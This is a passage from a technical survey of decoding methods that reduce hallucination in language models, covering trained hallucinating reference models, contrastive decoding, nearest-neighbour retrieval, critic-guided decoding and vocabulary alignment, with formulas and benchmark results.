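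Training the base version on a small number of false examples made it a worse reference. MC1 was 41.8 with the unaltered base version as the reference and 39.1 with a copy trained on 1,000 of ChatGPT's false answers. Zhang and colleagues also trained a copy on 294 wrong answers that Llama 2 itself had given, and using it as the reference gave 39.2. Real errors therefore seem more useful per example than invented ones, but only a copy trained on the full set of 10,000 clearly beat the base version.

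They also tried training the chat model on 3,500 true biographies instead of contrasting it with anything. Its FActScore fell from 63.8 to 28.7. It answered 99.5% of the requests, so it had apparently learned to write about people it knew little about. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) report in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* that new facts can do harm in another way. After a model learned that a fictional city called Bergadena is in Greece, it started making mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Learning that a meaningless code is in Greece did not have this effect.

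If training on true text can also make a model less factual, a copy trained that way might serve as a reference too. The closest thing to a test of this is DHI (diverse hallucination induction), by Guo, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *DHI*. They argue that a copy trained on particular errors learns to make only those. Their copy trains on true sentences instead, but with less weight on the words that contain the answer, so that it can fill the gap with whatever wrong answers it finds plausible. GPT-4o expanded short correct answers into 9,196 full sentences for this purpose. The loss, which training tries to minimize, is equivalent to

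`loss = -(sum of log p over other tokens) - a × (sum of log p over answer tokens)`

At a = 1 this is ordinary training, and at a = 0 the copy learns nothing from the answer. The training also stops later tokens from using the answer tokens, so that a disrupted answer does not spoil the rest of the sentence. The paper describes the loss as a penalty for correct answers, but the formula only reduces how much the copy learns from them.

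On TruthfulQA, the average of three multiple-choice scores was 40.1 with greedy decoding, 50.5 with induce-then-contrast decoding and 53.2 with DHI. DHI's advantage over induce-then-contrast decoding is uncertain because the older method scored only 40.5 on MC1 in this rerun, compared with 46.3 in its original paper. DHI scored 41.9 on MC1.

The most informative result comes from setting a to 0. Guo and colleagues describe the resulting copy as behaving like a standard language model, though by the formula its training skips the answers. Either way, it was not pushed towards false answers, yet using it as the reference still gave an average of 49.8. This gain over greedy decoding is three quarters of DHI's, and the score is close to what training on falsehoods achieved. The paper describes its data inconsistently, also mentioning training on 10,000 hallucinated pairs, so the result needs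 a cleaner test. But together with the contrast against the base version, it suggests much of the benefit on TruthfulQA comes from something other than learned falsehoods. For example, the contrast may favour the careful phrasing that chat training teaches, which would help on questions about misconceptions.

### Making the errors harder to avoid

Regularised contrastive decoding also uses false examples but tries to make each one more useful for training. Sheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Regularized Contrastive Decoding with Hard Negative Samples for LLM Hallucination Mitigation*, worry that a copy of the model trained on a limited set of falsehoods overfits it. They therefore use adversarial training, which alters each example to be as difficult as possible.

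A model represents each input token as a list of numbers called an embedding. For every question with a false answer, the method works out how the probability of that answer would change if the embeddings shifted slightly. It then shifts them in the direction that makes the false answer least probable:

`shift = -epsilon × g / |g|`

Here g is the gradient of the false answer's log probability with respect to the embeddings, |g| is its length, and epsilon is the size of the shift. The shifted inputs are the "hard negative samples". The copy learns to give the false answer for both the original and the shifted input, weighted equally, so it should err on a wider range of similar questions.

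For instance, one question is when the Rock and Roll Hall of Fame was built in Cleveland. The correct year is 1995, and a common wrong answer is 1986. For the third digit, the copy gives "8" a higher probability and "9" a lower one than the main model does, so contrasting the two favours the right year.

The next table shows results for Llama 2 7B Chat. FACTOR tests whether the model scores a true completion of a text higher than false ones. The last two rows give the percentage of short answers that exactly matched the reference output.

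| Benchmark | Greedy | Induce-then-contrast | Regularised |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, MC1 | 37.6 | 46.3 | 50.1 |
| TruthfulQA, MC2 | 54.6 | 69.1 | 74.4 |
| FACTOR, news | 65.1 | 65.1 | 65.4 |
| FACTOR, Wikipedia | 57.0 | 57.7 | 59.2 |
| FACTOR, expert questions | 66.1 | 68.6 | 78.8 |
| TriviaQA | 46.5 | 50.9 | 51.2 |
| Natural Questions | 23.5 | 26.2 | 26.6 |

The two largest gains over greedy decoding are 19.75 points on TruthfulQA's MC2 and 12.71 on FACTOR's expert questions. The expert set has only 236 items, so 12.71 points is 30 items. Sheng and colleagues also chose the kind of training data and the size of the shift separately for each benchmark, based on its results. The two gains therefore came from different references. The best one for TruthfulQA was trained on false summaries with an epsilon of 0.01, and the best one for the expert questions was trained on false answers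 with an epsilon of 1. With an epsilon of 0.1, the gain on the expert questions was 5.5 points.

The direction of the shift seems to matter. Replacing the adversarial shifts with random ones reduced MC1 to 38.3 and accuracy on the expert questions to 55.5, well below greedy decoding.

Their tests also bear on whether a trained reference preserves a model's other abilities, which was the reason for training one. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, induce-then-contrast decoding lowered accuracy from 54.8% to 49.8%, while the regularised version scored 55.0%. Zhang and colleagues had found a gain of 0.9 points on ARC questions and a loss of 0.3 on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. A trained reference may therefore preserve general ability, but this isn't guaranteed.

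### Inducing errors without training

*HICD* (Jiang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) induces hallucinations by disturbing selected attention heads, without changing any weights. To choose the heads, it pairs each question from the task at hand with its right answer and with wrong ones, then measures how sensitive the model's prediction of each answer is to each head's output. It combines these measurements into one score per head and selects the highest-scoring heads.

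In the selected heads, every token then attends equally to itself and to all tokens before it. The hundredth token, for example, gives each of the first hundred a weight of 1/100. The heads still pass on information but no longer give more weight to the relevant parts. DeCoRe instead sets the output of its chosen heads to zero. Jiang and colleagues compared this even attention with several alternatives on LLaMA 7B.

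| Reference | HellaSwag | OpenBookQA | TruthfulQA, MC1 | TruthfulQA, MC2 | FACTOR, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6 | 51.4 | 23.6 | 41.2 | 58.4 |
| Prompt to fabricate | 80.3 | 53.1 | 28.0 | 43.6 | 59.0 |
| Selected heads disabled | 80.4 | 54.0 | 25.1 | 51.8 | 59.3 |
| Selected heads attend evenly | 84.2 | 55.8 | 25.5 | 53.7 | 62.0 |

HICD does best where the answer depends on supplied text, as in HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most sensible continuation of a passage, and OpenBookQA, where the questions came with a relevant fact. The simple prompt worked better on MC1. With Llama 2 7B, HICD raised MC2 from 43.3 to 51.3 and lowered MC1 from 28.5 to 24.0, so it moved probability towards true answers but ranked the best one first less often.

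HICD also improved text generated from a source document. LLaMA 7B's FactKB score on XSum summaries rose from 47.2 to 61.3, and its accuracy on NQ-Swap, where a document contradicts the model's memory, rose from 56.3% to 69.6%. Context-aware decoding, which needs no labelled answers, reached 60.4 on XSum and 68.2% on NQ-Swap. Choosing heads therefore adds little when removing a document can produce the reference. HICD's main advantage is that it also works without a document, but it then needs right and wrong answers for the task.

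### Training the reference to fit a curve

Asymptotic probability decoding, by Chang and colleagues, also trains the model it subtracts, but without labelled errors. It is meant to fix the "obvious blindness" that arises when a contrast extrapolates linearly from the logits of a small and a large model. The method uses models of intermediate size to estimate where each token's probability would level off as models grow, then trains the small model so that the contrast produces that estimate.

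The curve for one token is

`p(s) = p_limit + a × exp(-max(0, b × (s - d)))`

where s is the logarithm of model size, p_limit is the probability at infinite size, and a, b and d are positive numbers that set the height, steepness and starting point of the decline. If a token's probability rises with model size, the method replaces each p with 1 - p, so that the curve always falls. Suppose a wrong name has probabilities of 0.42, 0.26 and 0.18 in three models whose sizes grow by equal factors. Each step halves the distance to 0.10, so the curve levels off there.

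The training text is a million lines of Wikipedia. At each point in it, every model in the family predicts the next token. The contrast between the largest model and the small one supplies a candidate for p_limit, and a separate small network proposes a, b and d. If no good curve connects the observed probabilities with the candidate, the loss is high, and training adjusts the small model. The loss has three parts:

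`loss = L1 + 10 × L2 + weight × L3`

L1 is the square root of the average squared distance between the curve and the probabilities from all models except the largest. L2 is the square root of the average amount by which the curve lies above the largest model's probability, and it counteracts a tendency to set the limit too high. L3 measures how far the small model's logits have moved from their original values. Without L3, training tends to push those logits to zero, and the contrast then has no effect. The weight on L3 is 0.8 for Pythia and 0.4 for OPT.

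After training, the decoder needs only the largest model and the adjusted small one, so it takes no more computation than an ordinary contrast. The table shows FactualityPrompts results for Pythia (6.9 billion parameters) and OPT (6.7 billion). The results in all rows come from sampling among at most the 20 most likely tokens. Diversity is the share of two-token sequences that are distinct.

| Model and decoding | Names not in the Wikipedia article | Continuations that Wikipedia supports | Diversity | Repetition |
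|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, ordinary, p = 0.8 | 43.3% | 5.4% | 29.7% | 1.3% |
| Pythia, contrast, p = 0.6 | 40.9% | 6.0% | 39.6% | 1.5% |
| Pythia, asymptotic, p = 0.6 | 40.0% | 6.6% | 38.8% | 2.7% |
| OPT, ordinary, p = 1 | 34.3% | 10.7% | 31.3% | 2.9% |
| OPT, contrast, p = 0.6 | 36.0% | 11.7% | 36.1% | 2.5% |
| OPT, asymptotic, p = 0.6 | 32.3% | 13.4% | 37.0% | 5.2% |

For Pythia, training the small model improved only slightly on the ordinary contrast. For OPT, the ordinary contrast slightly increased unsupported names, while training the small model led to a decrease. Severe repetition roughly doubled in both cases. Wikipedia supplied both the training text and the scoring standard, but the training targets were the models' own predictions, so the method had little opportunity to learn the answers.

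Human judges also rated 150 continuations per method for factuality. Combined with REAL sampling, the method scored 27% higher than nucleus sampling, although the two judges of each text agreed only loosely (a correlation of 0.39). On multiple-choice questions, the trained contrast did worse than the ordinary one for OPT, with 69.0% accuracy against 71.2% on SocialIQA, a test of social common sense. For Pythia, the trained contrast was slightly ahead on the same test, 69.1% to 68.8%.

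### Learning errors from preference data

*Decoupling Contrastive Decoding* (Chen, Yan et al., 2025) trains a reference for models that answer questions about images. It starts from preference data, which pair each image and question with a good response and a hallucinated one. Researchers often use such data to train the model itself by direct preference optimization (DPO), though the data could also train a judge of whether the image supports a response. DPO widens the gap in probability between the two responses. Because it constrains only that gap, it can lower the probability of both responses and damage other abilities.

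Decoupling contrastive decoding avoids training on the gap between good and hallucinated responses by learning from each separately. It was applied to LLaVA-1.5, in which a component called the projection converts image features into a form that the language model can read. The method trains two copies of the projection and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. One copy learns to make the good responses more probable, and the other does the same for the hallucinated ones. The decoder then applies the contrast formula, using the first copy for the main prediction and the second for the reference distribution. *Alleviating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Hallucination-Induced Optimization* (2024) had already trained an image model to hallucinate before contrasting with it.

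The hallucinated responses were the more useful half of the data. With one of the four preference data sets, training only the negative projection raised the score on MM-Vet, a set of open questions about images, from 23.7 to 29.4, while training only the positive one raised it to 24.3. The learned reference also worked better than hand-made ones, which scored 24.4 (adding noise to the image) and 25.1 (substituting a random image). On SEED-Bench, a general test of image understanding, the score stayed at 58.6, while DPO lowered it to between 54.5 and 57.4.

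The evidence that it reduces hallucination is less convincing. POPE tests whether a model can tell if an object is in a picture. On its hardest version, which uses objects that often appear alongside the ones shown, accuracy was 83.5% without the method and between 83.2% and 83.7% with it. On MMHal, which uses open questions, the hallucination rate fell from 70% to 60% with one data set but stayed at 69% or 70% with the other three. With those three, DPO achieved lower rates than the contrast. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) found that the contrastive image methods it tested amplified hallucinated object words more often than they suppressed them.

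### Errors the reference did not train on

A trained reference is useful only if it also errs on questions outside its training data, since nobody can list every false answer in advance. When Zhang and colleagues trained the copy on false summaries or false dialogues instead of false answers, MC1 on TruthfulQA fell only slightly, from 46.3 to 45.2 with summaries and 46.2 with dialogues. But ChatGPT wrote the falsehoods in all three formats, so the comparison doesn't test whether the copy learns the errors that a model makes by itself.

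The results of Sheng and colleagues are less consistent. For regularised contrastive decoding, false summaries gave the best MC1 score on TruthfulQA (50.1) and false answers the worst (43.1), even though TruthfulQA consists of questions. On FACTOR's expert questions, the order reversed, with false answers scoring 78.8 and false summaries 66.1, no better than greedy decoding. Combining all three formats lowered the MC1 score of induce-then-contrast decoding to 41.7, below that of any single format, which suggests that a lack of variety was not the main problem.

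The heads HICD chooses for one test work only partly on others. On OpenBookQA, heads chosen for that test gave 55.8% accuracy, and heads chosen for other tests gave between 52.2% and 54.4%, all above the 51.4% without a contrast. On FACTOR's news texts, heads chosen for that test raised accuracy from 58.4% to 61.9%, but heads chosen for four of the seven other tests lowered it. A user who doesn't know what kind of error to expect could therefore choose a reference that lowers accuracy.

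### From multiple choice to free writing

Most of the large gains come from multiple-choice tests, where the model only scores supplied answers. A contrast can reorder two answers even if the model would never have written either. In free writing, the model has to produce the right token itself, and the plausibility constraint excludes that token if the main prediction gives it too little probability.

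The gains in free text are therefore smaller. Induce-then-contrast decoding improved MC2 by 14.5 points but FActScore by only 2.5, and the model declined to write almost two thirds of the biographies. GPT-4 rated the contrastive biography more factual for 32 of 80 people and the greedy one more factual for 17. DHI reached a FActScore of 68.1, but Guo and colleagues trained the copy on falsified biographies for that test, so the result barely tests their idea of learning from true text.

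Short answers are an intermediate case. On TriviaQA, where the model had to produce the answers itself, induce-then-contrast decoding and its regularised version both gained more than 4 points over greedy decoding. DoLa and contrasting with a model of a different size each gained less than a point. These results are the best sign that a trained reference can help a model recall facts.

Sheng and colleagues also had models write answers to TruthfulQA. With the regularised method, 47.7% of the answers were both true and informative, compared with 41.2% for induce-then-contrast decoding and 19.2% for a contrast between two model sizes. They did not report a greedy decoding baseline, so we cannot tell from this test whether any of the three methods improved on it.

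## The view that generation should be pulled towards text known to be right

Subtracting a second prediction makes some tokens less likely but does not identify the right one among the rest. If a source or a collection of correct text is available, a decoder can instead favour tokens supported by that text. It can add a prediction based on stored text, or use a classifier to check each candidate token against the source. In principle, stored text can also supply facts the model never learned.

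### Looking up similar text

Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, start from the observation that "Dickens wrote" and "Dickens is the author of" call for the same next words. A model may represent the two phrases alike even if it cannot name a book by Dickens. Their nearest-neighbour language model uses this similarity to look up continuations. They first run an existing model over a collection of text. For every token, they store the hidden state the model computed from the preceding text, together with the token itself. During generation, the decoder finds the stored hidden states closest to the current one (1,024 of them in their tests) and computes

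`p_neighbours(w) is proportional to the sum of exp(-d) over all neighbours whose next token is w`

where d is the squared distance between the two hidden states. It then mixes the result with the model's own prediction:

`p_new(w) = lambda × p_neighbours(w) + (1 - lambda) × p_main(w)`

In the mayor example, the model gives "Lindqvist" a probability of 0.50 and "Okafor" 0.44. Suppose the neighbours come from recent news and give "Okafor" 0.80 and "Lindqvist" 0.20. With lambda at 0.25, "Okafor" gets 0.53 and "Lindqvist" 0.425, so the current mayor's name is now more probable.

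Because the formula adds probabilities instead of multiplying them, it can raise a token to which the model gave almost no probability. Lambda limits the size of this increase. Even if every neighbour has the right token, a wrong one stays ahead if the model's probability for it is higher by more than lambda / (1 - lambda), which is a third when lambda is 0.25.

Khandelwal and colleagues measured perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting existing text. On Wikipedia articles, looking up neighbours in the model's own training text lowered perplexity from 18.65 to 16.12. In another test, a model trained on 100 million tokens reached 13.73 by looking up neighbours in a store of 3 billion tokens, while a model trained on all 3 billion reached 15.17. Names and facts were common in the examples that improved most, so the researchers suggested that the method helps particularly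 with rare patterns such as factual knowledge.

Later tests cast doubt on this. In *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models*, Nishida, Morishita and colleagues (2025) found that for tokens occurring fewer than about 100,000 times in the store, the neighbours gave the right token a lower probability on average than GPT-2 XL did alone. Most of the rare tokens they looked for were not among the neighbours. The lookup improved the prediction of "song" but worsened that of "FreeBSD", an operating system. However, rare tokens are only a rough stand-in for rare facts, because an obscure fact can be stated in common words.

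Lower perplexity also did not lead to better writing. According to *kNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation* (2023), a store improved GPT-2 Small's predictions for only 42% of tokens. Perplexity still fell because some of those predictions improved a great deal. With the store, the names in the model's continuations of Wikipedia articles overlapped slightly less with those in the real articles (a score of 0.13, compared with 0.14 without it). Three professional editors preferred the plain model's text 51% of the time. As the generated text grew longer, the neighbours' prediction also became uncertain faster than the model's, perhaps because generated text is an unreliable query for the store.

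### When the store lacks the answer

Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024), in *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, repeated the tests on newer models with two stores, one of mathematics textbooks and one of general text that included Wikipedia. The mathematics store raised Llama 2 7B's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 10.63 to 11.33, so irrelevant neighbours do harm. Even the general store, with 610 million tokens, did not help with factual questions. They tested it with three models on Natural Questions and on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two places. Scores fell slightly in five of the six combinations and rose by 0.4 points in the sixth.

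They then made sure the right answer was always among the neighbours. Llama 3 8B's score rose from 23.6 to 46.4 on Natural Questions and from 25.1 to 49.9 on HotpotQA. Poor retrieval therefore explains much of the failure, but about half of the answers were still wrong because other neighbours outweighed the right one. For example, when the question was which actor had appeared in both *Stargate SG-1* and *Twin Peaks*, the neighbours were actors from *Stargate SG-1*, because each lookup matches the text so far and does not combine two articles.

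Stores also take up a lot of space. *MLP Memory* (2025) reports that the store for about 100 million tokens of Wikipedia takes up nearly 500 gigabytes, even for GPT-2 Small. The paper replaces the store with a small network trained to imitate the neighbours' prediction. *Memory Decoder at Scale* (2026) continues this work on trained memories.

### Storing examples of a task

A store can be much smaller if it contains examples of the task instead of a large body of text. *Reference Trustable Decoding* (Shi, Yao and colleagues, 2024) stores the model's hidden state after each example question, together with the correct answer. The decoder finds the nearest examples, gives closer ones more weight, and mixes the result with the model's prediction using the same formula as before. For multiple-choice questions, the paper sets lambda to 1, so the answer depends only on the nearest examples. (This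 is not the group that developed context-aware decoding.)

Across six models and several multiple-choice tests, average accuracy rose from 56.4% to 63.3%. Putting five worked examples in the prompt instead raised it to 65.3%, and combining the two raised it to 68.9%.

The stored answers seem to help the decoder output the option that the model's hidden state already favours, rather than supply new facts. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, the method raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 53.3% to 71.4%. A store built from a different science test gave the same 71.4%, and one built from MMLU gave 71.2%. Part of the gain may also come from the format. Without the store, Llama 2 7B gave no usable answer to 8.6% of questions, whereas the neighbours can only produce valid options.

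In a test closer to hallucination, Shi, Yao and colleagues built a store from Wikipedia. Using it raised Llama 2 7B Chat's accuracy on OpenBookQA from 39.0% to 44.4%, while adding Wikipedia text to the prompt lowered accuracy to 29.0%. The prompt method was a weak baseline, since it did worse than the model alone.

### Adding predictions made while reading correct answers

Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Decoding for Improving Truthfulness in Open-ended Generation*, apply the idea directly to hallucination. Their method runs the model on correct answers to sample questions. At each position, it stores the model's logits for all possible next tokens, paired with an embedding that represents the meaning of the last eight tokens. A small separate model computes the embedding. Ten questions from TruthfulQA yield 313 such pairs. The stored logits are the model's own predictions,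 so they need not favour the token that actually came next in the correct answer.

During generation, the method embeds the latest eight tokens and compares them with every stored embedding. It measures cosine similarity, which is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction. It keeps all stored pairs with a similarity above 0.7, averages their logits with more weight on the closer matches, and adds the result to the model's logits:

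`new logit(w) = main logit(w) + alpha × average stored logit(w)`

Alpha is 0.5, and the decoder takes the token with the highest total. If no stored pair is similar enough, the model's logits stay as they are.

Adding logits amounts to multiplying probabilities, so with a single match, the new probability is proportional to p_main(w) × p_stored(w)^alpha. The contrast formula instead divides by its reference distribution.

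In one of Nguyen and colleagues' examples, the model has written "The" and is about to name an animal. The tokens "Yet", "co" and "ok" have similar logits. Greedy decoding picks "Yet" and produces "The Yeti", which is wrong. The stored logits favour "co", and with them the model writes "The coelacanth", a real fish. The stored logits are needed only for the first token of the name, because the model can complete the rest.

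Another example shows how loose a match can be. Qwen2.5 7B is asked when a system for classifying hospital cases took effect, and has written "on October 1, 20". For the next digit, it gives "2" a logit of 33.4 and "0" a logit of 32.4, which leads to the wrong year, 2023. The only match in the store is "August 23, 20", with a similarity of 0.76 and logits of 19.5 for "2" and 44.8 for "0". The decoder adds half of each to the model's own logits, giving about 43 for "2" and 55 for "0", so it writes "0". The model then adds "8" without further help, which gives the right year, 2008. But the match had nothing to do with hospitals, and it favoured any year from 2000 to 2009. It would have pushed the model towards "0" even if 2023 had been correct.

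### How it compares with other methods

Nguyen and colleagues filled each store from 100 examples and tested four models. They used 417 questions from TruthfulQA, 633 from WikiQA (questions about facts in Wikipedia) and 805 from Alpaca (general instructions). Another language model judged whether each answer was true and whether it was informative. The table gives the percentage of true answers multiplied by the percentage of informative answers.

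| Model and test | Greedy | Context-aware | DoLa | Instructive | Examples in prompt | Nearest-neighbour | Retrieval-augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, TruthfulQA | 41.1 | 36.9 | 41.1 | 37.5 | 37.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, WikiQA | 50.4 | 46.6 | 50.0 | 49.5 | 45.9 | 50.6 | 51.5 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, Alpaca | 37.2 | 34.7 | 38.1 | 33.9 | 39.6 | 37.7 | 38.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, TruthfulQA | 52.3 | 50.5 | 53.3 | 54.0 | 49.4 | 52.2 | 54.6 |
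| Qwen2.5 7B, WikiQA | 68.7 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 66.6 | 66.7 | 69.4 | 69.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Alpaca | 56.4 | 53.6 | 56.4 | 55.2 | 57.1 | 55.8 | 57.8 |
| Mistral 7B, TruthfulQA | 55.7 | 54.5 | 55.9 | 55.6 | 56.7 | 55.7 | 57.9 |
| Mistral 7B, WikiQA | 71.8 | 68.6 | 72.0 | 70.8 | 65.3 | 70.3 | 72.9 |
| Mistral 7B, Alpaca | 58.8 | 56.2 | 60.4 | 58.2 | 59.0 | 58.2 | 59.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B, TruthfulQA | 58.3 | 60.3 | 59.1 | 61.8 | 62.4 | 59.2 | 63.3 |
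| Gemma 2 9B, WikiQA | 79.2 | 77.2 | 78.6 | 80.2 | 75.6 | 79.5 | 81.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B, Alpaca | 61.9 | 67.0 | 62.5 | 65.4 | 64.4 | 62.2 | 64.9 |

Retrieval-augmented decoding beat greedy decoding in all 12 rows and had the best score in nine. Most gains were small. For example, the truthfulness of Qwen2.5 7B on WikiQA rose by 0.8 points, or five answers. The consistency across rows is better evidence than any single row. A second judge also ranked the method first on TruthfulQA with Qwen2.5 7B, but put its gain over greedy decoding at 1.2 points instead of 2.3.

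Context-aware decoding did worse than greedy decoding in ten rows, but this is weak evidence about its intended use because the questions came without a document to remove. Judging by the prompts they list, Nguyen and colleagues removed only the instruction to answer in one or two sentences. Instructive decoding, which contrasts the model's usual predictions with those it makes when told to give the opposite of what was asked, clearly helped only Gemma. DoLa stayed within 1.6 points of greedy decoding throughout. The nearest-neighbour method also had an unusually hard test because its store held 100 examples instead of millions of tokens.

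In tests on dialogue and summarization, Qwen2.5 3B improved most, with the share of its dialogue replies containing hallucinations falling from 33.7% to 27.9%. The rate changed by a point or less in the other seven combinations of model and task, and it rose for Mistral's summaries. Nguyen and colleagues did not test the method on long texts such as biographies.

### What the stored answers contribute

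If the method works by finding relevant facts, a store about other subjects should help little. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by swapping the TruthfulQA and WikiQA stores. More than half of the average gain over greedy decoding remained on TruthfulQA, but only about a quarter remained on WikiQA, where Qwen2.5 3B scored 2 points below greedy decoding.

When the similarity threshold is lowered to 0.1, the method accepts windows barely related to the current text, yet Qwen2.5 7B still scored 53.8 on TruthfulQA, compared with 54.6 at the usual threshold and 52.3 with greedy decoding. This also suggests that much of the benefit may come from a general push towards the way correct answers are phrased.

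Some of the gain on TruthfulQA also depended on identical wording. When Nguyen and colleagues excluded stored windows that exactly matched the current one, this model's gain fell from 2.3 points to 0.9. This made no difference on WikiQA. The matching windows could be stock phrases or facts that occur in both the stored and the tested answers.

The method can run with ten examples, but it helps more with 100. On TruthfulQA, the average gain across the four models rose from 1.3 points to 2.9. A stronger push did not help. With alpha at 1, Qwen2.5 7B scored 50.2, lower than with greedy decoding.

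The method also rarely changes confident predictions. It changed almost no tokens in the half of decoding steps with the lowest entropy, but 37% in the quarter with the highest. This protects correct answers, but the method will rarely correct an error the model makes with high confidence. The method needs only one prediction from the main model per token, plus a lookup of about 5 milliseconds. The stores took up between 3 and 24 gigabytes because each entry contains a logit for every token in the vocabulary.

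### Judging each token against the source

A classifier can check support directly, without any stored answers. Lango and Dušek (2023), in *Critic-Driven Decoding for Mitigating Hallucinations in Data-to-text Generation*, use one for models that turn data, such as "town, mayor, Okafor", into sentences. Their classifier, called the critic, receives the data and the text so far, including a candidate for the next token. It estimates the probability that the text matches the data. The decoder multiplies this estimate by the token's own probability:

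`p_new(w) is proportional to p_main(w) × p_critic(match | data, prefix, w)^lambda`

With lambda at 1, this is Bayes' rule for the probability of a token given that the text matches the data. A smaller lambda gives the critic less weight. Suppose the data name Okafor as mayor, and the critic estimates a 90% chance of a match for "Okafor" and 10% for "Lindqvist". If their usual probabilities are 0.44 for "Okafor" and 0.50 for "Lindqvist", "Okafor" gets 89% of the two names' combined probability at lambda = 1. It gets 60% at lambda = 0.25, the value Lango and Dušek used for most of their tests.

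The critic scores only the five most probable tokens to save time, so it cannot promote a correct token outside those five. Its weight increases gradually over the first five tokens of a text because its scores for shorter texts were unreliable.

Lango and Dušek trained the critic with the beginnings of human-written descriptions as examples of matching text. They tried five ways of producing examples that do not match. The simplest replaces the last word with a random one, and another inserts random sentences and words. A third takes likely next words from a model that has not received the data. The last two use the generator that the critic is meant to guide. One takes the generator's likely next words, and the other takes its whole texts from the point where they depart from the human version.

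In the table, "consistent" is the share of texts that a separate classifier judged to agree with the data. WebNLG contains descriptions of facts, and OpenDialKG contains dialogue. For the last column, five experts checked 100 WebNLG texts from each version without knowing which version had produced them.

| Source of the wrong examples | Consistent, WebNLG | Consistent, OpenDialKG | Major hallucinations, WebNLG |
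|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 84.1% | 74.8% | 40% |
| Random last word | 85.5% | 79.6% | 30% |
| Random sentences and words | 86.8% | 75.4% | 29% |
| Model without the data | 85.9% | 71.3% | 29% |
| Generator's next words | 83.4% | 73.9% | 37% |
| Generator's whole texts | 83.9% | 71.2% | 37% |

The best critics removed about a quarter of the major hallucinations. The critic trained on random last words also reduced the share of texts that left out information from 25% to 20%, so it did not improve faithfulness merely by leaving more out. For descriptions of five or more facts, it reduced major hallucinations by 20 points.

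However, a poor critic can do harm. Three of the five critics lowered consistency on OpenDialKG. The two trained on the generator's own text did worst on WebNLG, although they classified about 92% of validation examples correctly. A likely reason is that their training treated many correct paraphrases of the human-written references as errors. A critic trained this way pulls the text towards the references' wording and away from other correct ways of stating the same facts.

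### Matching human text on average

Ji, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Decoding as Direct Metrics Optimization*, pull the model towards human writing in general. They did not design their method, DAEMON, to reduce hallucination. It matches human texts on measures of repetition, coherence, diversity and information content. Among all distributions over texts whose averages on these measures equal those of human texts, DAEMON looks for the one closest to the model's own. The solution has the form

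`p_new(text) is proportional to p_model(text) × exp(-(mu_1 × f_1(text) + ... + mu_K × f_K(text)))`

where each f is a measure and each mu is a weight that makes the average come out right. Suppose 40% of a model's texts are repetitive, compared with 10% of human texts, and f is 1 for a repetitive text and 0 otherwise. The weight mu is then ln 6, or about 1.79, which makes each repetitive text six times less likely relative to the others. Their total weight falls from 0.40 to 0.067, against 0.60 for the rest, which gives the desired 10%.

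DAEMON cannot compute this for every possible text, so it has the model write 25 candidates, weights each by the exponential factor, and draws one. With GPT-2 XL on Wikipedia, it scored 62.5 on coherence and 92.2 on diversity, close to the human scores of 62.3 and 92.5. Nucleus sampling matched human diversity but scored only 57.3 on coherence. Because DAEMON was set to match these measures, the human evaluation is more informative. For coherence, judges preferred DAEMON's text in 66% of comparisons and nucleus sampling's in 15%.

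None of this tests factual accuracy. Researchers could add a measure of support to the formula, but matching the human average on it would be the wrong goal wherever human texts are unsupported. Most of the human sentences in WikiBio add information missing from the table, so DAEMON's target would be to add such information just as often. It would need a stricter target, and at least one of its 25 candidates would have to be right.

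## What the methods assume about how generated text corresponds to its reference

A decoder can subtract, add or average any two predictions that cover the same tokens, but this helps only if the predictions correspond in the way the method assumes. Methods that contrast two predictions assume that they differ in the evidence or skill of interest and in little else. Methods that use a store of correct answers assume that passages with similar wording should continue with similar words. When an assumption fails, the comparison may have no effect or may favour the wrong token.

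### Both predictions use the same tokens

The contrast formula compares a token's probability in the main prediction with its probability in the reference distribution, so both distributions must cover the same tokens. Context-aware decoding, DoLa and DeCoRe meet this condition because one model makes both predictions. When the reference comes from a second model, the two models may split text into different tokens.

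*XBridge* (2026), a paper on passing information between language models, reports that Qwen2.5's vocabulary includes 85% of Llama 3.1's tokens but only 32% of Mistral 7B's. In 100 questions from HotpotQA, 3% of Llama's tokens and 12% of Mistral's had no direct counterpart. The unmatched tokens were mostly multi-digit numbers for Llama, and words and proper nouns for Mistral, so the mismatches tend to involve tokens that convey facts.

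Suppose the main model has a single token for "1995", while the reference model writes one digit at a time. The reference model's probability for "1" covers every number that starts with 1, so it can't be meaningfully compared with the main model's probability for "1995". The decoder has to multiply the reference model's probabilities for the four digits in turn. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) describes a general algorithm that converts token probabilities into probabilities for single bytes (in English text, a byte is usually one character) without changing how probable each text is, so a decoder can combine models with different vocabularies. A researcher can check whether this is necessary by counting the names and dates in a test set that the two models split into tokens differently.

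### Both predictions continue the same text

Every contrastive method compares two predictions that continue the same prefix. Tao and Agrawal state explicitly that in context-aware decoding, the two inputs at each step contain the same generated text and differ only in whether they include the document.

The reference distribution shows how the model would continue, without the document, an answer that it began with the document available. The model would often have written a different answer by itself. The partial answer also gives the reference information from the document. For instance, once the text has introduced Okafor as a former teacher, the model can predict "school" in the next sentence with or without the document.

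In *CRoPS*, Anand, Jha and colleagues (2026) measured this leak in models that describe images. At each step they computed the distance between the predictions with and without the image, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no token in common). The distance fell sharply as the description grew. A contrast that removes the image therefore has little effect late in a description, which is where they saw more hallucinations. In one example, a model using a method of this kind described a snowy hillside above a lake and then added a cow that was not in the image.

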